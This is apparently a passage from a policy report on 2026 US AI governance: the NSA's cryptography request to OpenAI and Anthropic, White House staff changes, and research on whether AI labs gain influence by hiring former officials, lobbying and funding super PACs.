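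An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

The answer affects the older argument over chips. If the official is right, protecting American models from mass copying could slow China more than the administration's critics expect, even while Nvidia sells chips there. Anthropic could reply that Chinese companies still need chips to train on the copied answers and to run the finished model. Preventing copying and restricting chip sales could both help, and an official alarmed by distillation could support both.

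Preventing it is hard for the labs because each request can look like ordinary work. A lab could require every customer to prove their identity, but that would drive away some honest ones.

### The NSA's request on cryptography

Cryptography keeps bank transfers, private messages and military orders secret. It depends on mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve, so an AI model that finds a shortcut could put them at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses and told the government about them.

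In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would be limited to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a summary on Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

The companies replied on December 5 with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

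The labs and the NSA agreed that such findings needed careful handling but disagreed, at least in public, over whether the research should continue. The agency had an understandable case against continuing, because replacing a widely used form of encryption takes years and a leaked method would help criminals and foreign spies immediately. But the NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it may also have uses for a weakness nobody else knows about.

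Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. This is a strong objection to a long pause, because researchers in another country could find the same weakness while American defenders waited. A short delay to repair a specific weakness would be easier to justify.

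As far as the reports show, the NSA made a request rather than giving an order. But it sets the threshold for which models fall under Trump's June testing order, so the labs can't treat it like any other outside critic. Anthropic and OpenAI answered together, even though in February OpenAI had taken over work for the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with the department.

### Wiles leaves, and Clayton takes over

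On October 16, Trump said there was "zero chance" that he would replace Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 3 elections, and Wiles resigned two days later. On November 6, Trump announced that her deputy, Stephen Miller, would take over the following Monday. *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026) cites sources who called her departure a mutual decision. One source said Trump had not asked her to go but couldn't stop blaming her for the defeat.

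Wiles's departure seems to have had nothing to do with AI policy, but it may have affected the labs more than any of the hires that officials complained about. She was often the last person Trump consulted before a big decision, and she had met Amodei in April when the government wanted Mythos. The Information described a "void" in AI and cyber policy after she and others left.

Miller's views on frontier AI are less clear. According to a Semafor report excerpted in Political Wire's *Stephen Miller Shuts Door On Big Business* (2026), the change ended access that chief executives had used to soften policies or seek favours. Semafor's examples were about immigration, where Wiles and David Sacks, the former AI czar, had helped executives talk Trump out of his aides' harshest plans. Losing that help could matter to labs that employ foreign researchers, but the examples don't show how Miller would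 handle a dispute over testing or a Pentagon contract.

Day-to-day responsibility for AI had already passed to Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August and AI czar in October. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton was now leading discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is an unusual role for an intelligence chief. Vance and Bessent joined his Super Intelligence Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), so some people the labs already knew were still involved.

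In late November Clayton took on a third job because Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was leaving. Sources told Axios that the departure was amicable, that Cairncross didn't want to serve another two years, and that he was going now so the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took it over in January. But Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, wrote that Miller had reportedly pushed for Cairncross's removal, arguing that he lacked the credentials. Both accounts may be partly true, since an official who has lost the chief of staff's support has less reason to stay.

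Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that she was at first going to run the office as acting head, but Trump then decided to nominate her for the permanent job, with Clayton filling in until the Senate confirms her. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) cited a former official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) who said this arrangement could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that it was temporary and that Clayton's jobs overlapped anyway.

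Replacing Cairncross with Davies could hurt Anthropic. He had held technical meetings with the company's leaders that summer, after the export controls took its models offline. The Senate confirmed Davies to her Pentagon post about a year ago, so she was presumably the chief information officer whose March memo gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The memo carried out Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's decision and doesn't show what she thought of it. Davies also has nearly two decades of experience in technology, while Cairncross had no formal background in cybersecurity when he took the job.

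OpenAI lost the same contacts, but in October it hired Thomas Lind, Cairncross's former head of policy, who had left the government in June. In November it hired Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary. If Lind counted as senior staff, he can't ask the White House for official action on OpenAI's behalf until June 2027.

The turnover may also make officials more dependent on the labs. The cyber director's office has shrunk during Trump's second term, and a CISA official told Sabin that the administration might in some ways "cede the narrative back to the companies". CISA, which has to help design the framework for testing frontier models, had only an acting director. Trump's nominee to run it, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, faced opposition from both parties. The agency was also rebuilding after earlier layoffs. About 400 candidates were going through hiring or security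 checks, and it planned to recruit at least 600 more.

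## Whether hiring former officials buys influence: the evidence

Sean Cairncross's departure may make Thomas Lind, his former head of policy, less useful to OpenAI, depending on what companies gain from hiring former officials.

Lind has just lost an important contact, which makes him less useful to OpenAI if it hired him for his contacts, but not if it hired him for his knowledge of how the government handles software flaws. A hire can also signal allegiance, which is most useful while the new employee's party or old colleagues are in power. And it may influence officials still in government, because those who hope to work at OpenAI have a reason to treat it favorably.

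Economists have tested most of these explanations by studying congressional lobbyists and patent examiners, but nobody seems to have measured what an AI company gains from hiring a former White House aide.

### When a lobbyist's old boss leaves

Well-connected lobbyists may also be unusually able, so their high fees don't prove that clients are paying for contacts. To separate the two explanations, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied how the revenue of lobbyists who had been congressional staff changed when the politician they had worked for left Congress. The lobbyists lost their connection to a sitting member but kept their knowledge, so a fall in revenue would suggest that clients had been paying for the connection.

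"Revolving Door Lobbyists" uses lobbying disclosures from 1998 to 2008, divided into half-years. It models the logarithm of a lobbyist's revenue as the sum of a constant for that lobbyist, an effect for each half-year, β times the number of the lobbyist's former bosses still in office, and some controls. The constant accounts for lasting differences in talent. The half-year effects vary by party and chamber, so a bad year for everyone tied to Senate Republicans doesn't distort the result. With these differences accounted for, β estimates the value of having a former boss in office.

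Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that when a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24 percent of their revenue on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop came within six months and lasted. It was larger when the senator had been more powerful. Lobbyists lost substantial revenue if their former boss had sat on the Senate's Finance or Appropriations committees, or on the House's tax-writing committee. Other lobbyists had no detectable loss.

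This is good evidence that clients pay for access to particular people. But the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, so clients were also paying for something else, perhaps knowledge or other contacts. The Senate result is based on only 88 lobbyists. Revenue also measures what clients think a contact is worth, and they may overestimate it.

### Contacts against expertise

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) directly compared connections and expertise among about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had given money to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues.

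When politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to switch issues too. A lobbyist who had worked on health care, for example, might start working on defence because a congressman they knew had done so. This suggests that these lobbyists' main asset was their connections rather than their knowledge of an issue.

Clients also paid more for contacts than for expertise. A lobbying firm earned 8 to 10 percent more for work that involved a lobbyist with a relevant connection, and 3 to 5 percent more for work that involved a relevant specialist. White House experience brought the largest premium: a team made up entirely of White House veterans cost about 20 percent more, compared with 12 percent for a team of former members of Congress. The labs' interest in such people is therefore not unusual. The 20 percent figure is uncertain, though, because few of the lobbyists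 had worked in the White House and those who had may have been exceptional in other ways.

Expertise mattered more when lobbyists dealt with the other party. About 26 percent of the specialists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 17 percent of the non-specialists. Politicians seem more willing to listen to an opponent who knows the subject. Anthropic's talks with the Commerce Department in June 2026 fit this pattern, since they went better after Tom Brown, a technical founder, took a leading role.

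### Allegiance

There is less research on allegiance. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists associated with a party earned more when that party was in power, and that lobbyists followed politicians to new issues only if the two shared a party. Both results are consistent with party ties serving as a signal of loyalty, but contacts explain them equally well, because lobbyists have more powerful contacts when their party is in power.

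The signal seems to have harmed Anthropic. David Sacks accused the company of retaining liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. He apparently said this during his quarrel with Dario Amodei in autumn 2025, so the complaint about hires would have been public months before his widely read post of March 2026.

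Officials had other signs of Anthropic's politics. Reed Hastings, the founder of Netflix, sits on its board, and he and his wife have given more than $20 million to Democrats in recent years, according to the New York Post story *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Since February 2026 the board has also included Chris Liddell, who worked for Trump. With both men on the board, its membership doesn't clearly show either party where Anthropic stands, so an official is likely to notice whichever director confirms what he already thinks.

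### Jobs for officials still in office

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for better-paid work at the law firms that file the applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who judged them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

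Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. It is very unlikely that they did this by choosing easy applications, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field.

This could have an innocent explanation, since an examiner who admires a firm's work might approve more of it and later want to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at other possible employers. An examiner who wants to move to a particular city doesn't know which firm there will have a vacancy, so he has reason to be lenient with all of them. Examiners did grant 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed in government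 did not.

The extra patents seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality.

This study comes closest to showing influence, because it tracks official decisions and not only fees. It doesn't show that anyone made a deal, and Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern. Other agencies may work differently. Earlier studies of bank examiners tended not to find capture, and one study found that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission hired its harsher prosecutors. Officials may be tough to show future employers their skill.

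### What AI policy experts think

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked people who work on AI policy which kinds of industry influence mattered most. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mainly with academics, think-tank staff and current or former congressional aides. They did not approach anyone working at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI.

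Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews. This means deciding which problems officials discuss, for example by persuading them that regulation would give China the lead. Experts also mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

The experts disagreed about the revolving door. Two thought it wasn't yet a major issue in AI, while others expected it to become one once there were rules to interpret, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. One expert recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had gone to work for Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The hire may have helped, but Microsoft would have had a strong claim to a seat anyway.

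Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence produced it. By that standard, neither hiring an official nor successfully lobbying for a good law is capture. Most of the experts feared that capture would make regulation too weak. Only three discussed the danger that Sacks sees in Anthropic, that a company might use regulation against its competitors.

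The interviews are informed opinion from before Trump's second term. A newer study of press coverage of major AI events identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture" and compared them with the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The list is useful for recognising these methods, but news stories are weak evidence of how often they work.

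### What carries over to the White House

Contacts should matter more in a White House where a few people make the decisions, but they should also lose their value faster. In May 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on model testing after speaking to Sacks and two technology executives, so access to Sacks was valuable that week. But by the end of November, Susie Wiles, Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross had all left or were leaving, while senators serve six-year terms.

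Dean Ball's case shows how quickly a former official's connections can weaken. The Revolving Door Project's profile of him lists Sacks, Krishnan and Michael Kratsios, who got him the job, as senior colleagues from his time in government. By the time Ball started at OpenAI in July 2026, only Kratsios still worked full-time in the White House, and Sacks soon began criticising Ball in public. The Senate study treats a former boss in office as an asset, but a former colleague can also become an opponent.

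Ball may have more useful contacts at lower levels of government. He is still a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and the profile lists former staff and fellows of that think tank at the National Security Council and the State Department. Another, Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, ran its AI policy team before becoming a senior adviser at CAISI, the federal testing centre. The profile doesn't show that he has asked any of them for anything.

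Knowledge should keep its value longer, though that depends on the kind. Someone who understands how the Pentagon approves software for classified networks will still be useful after the next reshuffle, but knowledge of which White House aide decides on model releases may be out of date by the winter.

The patent study applies best to CAISI staff and to officials who buy software. Like examiners, they make repeated technical judgements about companies that could offer them much better pay. But there are only a few frontier labs, so a tester who wanted a job in the industry might go easy on all of them, and comparing the labs' results would not reveal it. Or the tester might, like the prosecutors, look for an impressive flaw, since labs also hire people who can break their models.

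Tabakovic and Wollmann's study is much harder to apply to someone like Ball, because it compares how the same examiner treated many firms, and Ball worked on one plan that applied to everybody. He helped write a plan that the labs liked and joined one of them, OpenAI, eleven months after it came out. Three facts count against reading the job as a reward: OpenAI approached him the year after the plan came out, he had long been sceptical of regulation, and the plan also helped OpenAI's competitors.

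### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies can also seek influence by lobbying, and the labs' spending on it has grown quickly. Companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending each quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later, while OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. Both companies set records in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026).

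Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter, when Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The labs still spend little by the standards of the technology industry. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

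Some of this money buys contacts without the company hiring anyone. In the first half of the year, Anthropic paid outside lobbying firms $1.54 million and OpenAI paid them $660,000, according to the Revolving Door Project. Companies' own lobbying totals normally include these payments, so adding them to those totals would count them twice. One of Anthropic's firms was Ballard Partners, where Wiles used to work. Anthropic may have lost part of what it was paying for when she resigned, much as a lobbyist loses business when a senator retires.

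Anthropic's lobbyists met White House and Commerce Department officials in the second quarter, and export controls were among their main subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the same quarter, the Commerce Department imposed and then withdrew export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Companies lobby harder when they are in trouble, so a simple comparison of spending and results would make lobbying look harmful to the companies that do it.

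The labs and their backers have put much more money into elections than into lobbying, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Earle reported that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation. That is more than eleven times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. A rival network, Leading the Future, is funded largely by an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI.

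*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records for The Intercept, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Groups close to Anthropic supported him, Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost.

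AI super PACs then became more cautious, putting only 5 percent of their direct spending into competitive general election races. Their biggest general election bet still lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The filings also make it hard to see who paid for what. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

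Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic's $40 million is a large exception, though it supports the broader point that companies are paying for both sides of the argument.

Campaign money affects the executive branch only indirectly, through a president who wants his party to win and a Congress that can investigate his officials.

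### The case against these hires, and the reply

The Revolving Door Project argues that AI companies hire former officials to get weaker rules and larger contracts. It worries most that former Biden officials now at the labs will return to government under a Democratic president, especially to jobs in AI policy and procurement.

The Revolving Door Project argues that the private sector offers plenty of work outside AI and government relations, even for the former officials pushed out by Trump's cuts, so their choice to help an AI company gain political power is "revealing". It also criticizes the current administration, arguing that the investors and temporary advisers around Trump explain his AI policy better than his own statements do.

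The Project has good evidence of which officials joined which companies, but weak evidence of the effects. Its staff searched for former Biden officials at AI companies and checked their careers against biographies and government records. This method can't show what share of Biden's officials made such a move, or whether any of them changed a government decision. Anthropic's 14 hires from the Biden administration clearly didn't win over Trump's officials, but the Project is worried about influence over a future Democratic administration, which nobody can test yet.

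Some argue that government and industry each need people who understand the other. *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argued that government should be able to recruit excellent people from companies, and that companies will naturally want people who know government. Despite their findings, Tabakovic and Wollmann warned against concluding that officials should have to wait longer before taking industry jobs. Such rules could deter talented people from public service, and the hope of a good job later may make officials work harder now. Wei and colleagues also thought some industry involvement was desirable because regulators lack technical knowledge, though they wanted the government to develop more of its own.

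Collin Burns's removal from CAISI supports the reply, since the government lost someone who knew how frontier labs work. But the need for expertise is a better argument against banning people from jobs than against limiting what they do in them. The government loses little knowledge if a former Pentagon official at OpenAI can't sell to her old office for a year or two. The Project's case is strongest in procurement and testing, where a single decision can be worth a great deal to one company.

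The evidence that hiring buys influence is weaker for people who write general policy. According to the Project's profile, Ball and OpenAI both support federal preemption of state AI laws, and both opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required large developers to test their models for safety. Ball held these views before OpenAI employed him. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described something similar in universities, where companies support people who already agree with them and so don't have to pay anyone to change their mind. This is less sinister than buying an opinion, but it still gives one side of a debate more money and a larger audience.

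### The cases compared

The table compares four hires or appointments that officials or government staff reportedly objected to with three that drew no reported objection. If personnel choices caused the government to punish labs, formal action should follow the first group more often. The three-month window starts at the announcement or, for Anthropic's Biden-era staff, at the first report of complaints.

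| Hire or appointment | Objections? | Disagreement that came before | Formal action within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI Safety Institute, April 2024 | Yes, from NIST staff | The institute's research grants and its ties to effective altruism | None known against a lab |
| Anthropic's Biden-era staff, May 2025 | Yes | State AI laws and chip exports | None against Anthropic, which won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July |
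| Ann O'Leary, OpenAI, January 2026 | None reported | Federal support for data centres | None against OpenAI, which won a Pentagon agreement in February |
| Chris Liddell, Anthropic's board, February 2026 | None reported | Limits on military use of Claude | Trump's order to stop using Claude, and the supply-chain risk designations |
| Collin Burns, CAISI, April 2026 | Yes | The designations and Anthropic's lawsuits | Export controls on two Anthropic models in June |
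| Dean Ball, OpenAI, June 2026 | Yes | The Anthropic designation, and federal control over model releases | None known over the hire, though the FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic that summer |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic, August 2026 | None reported | The designations and the export controls | The FTC's demand for testimony from Anthropic executives in October |

The harshest action followed Liddell's appointment, while Pentagon agreements followed both the complaints about Anthropic's Biden staff and OpenAI's hire of O'Leary, a Democrat. These cases show that hiring Trump's people doesn't always protect a lab and that hiring Democrats doesn't always get it punished, but they can't rule out a weaker tendency in either direction.

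Timing is especially weak evidence in Anthropic's case. The government took formal action against the company in late February, early March and mid-June of 2026. A hire on any day between New Year and June 12, except for about seven days, would have been followed by formal action within three months. The export controls that came after Burns's removal are therefore almost no evidence about Burns, and the jailbreak that Amazon reported gave officials a separate reason to impose them.

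A lab also has more reason to look for a well-connected director or a diplomat when it expects trouble in Washington, so bad news soon after such an appointment does not necessarily mean the appointment failed. To judge whether Liddell helped, one would need to know what Hegseth would have done without him.

These seven cases aren't a fair sample either. Most are known because relations were already bad or the person was prominent. The Revolving Door Project counted 36 Biden officials hired by OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and most of those hires drew no reported reaction. Counting only formal actions also misses informal pressure. For example, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied eight days after Ball announced his move. The request probably had nothing to do with him, but outsiders couldn't distinguish it from one that did.

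Officials' explanations, such as Emil Michael's memo on Anthropic, are better evidence than the timing of events. Calendars, call records and internal messages could settle more of these questions, particularly whether a former official contacted an old colleague shortly before a decision changed.
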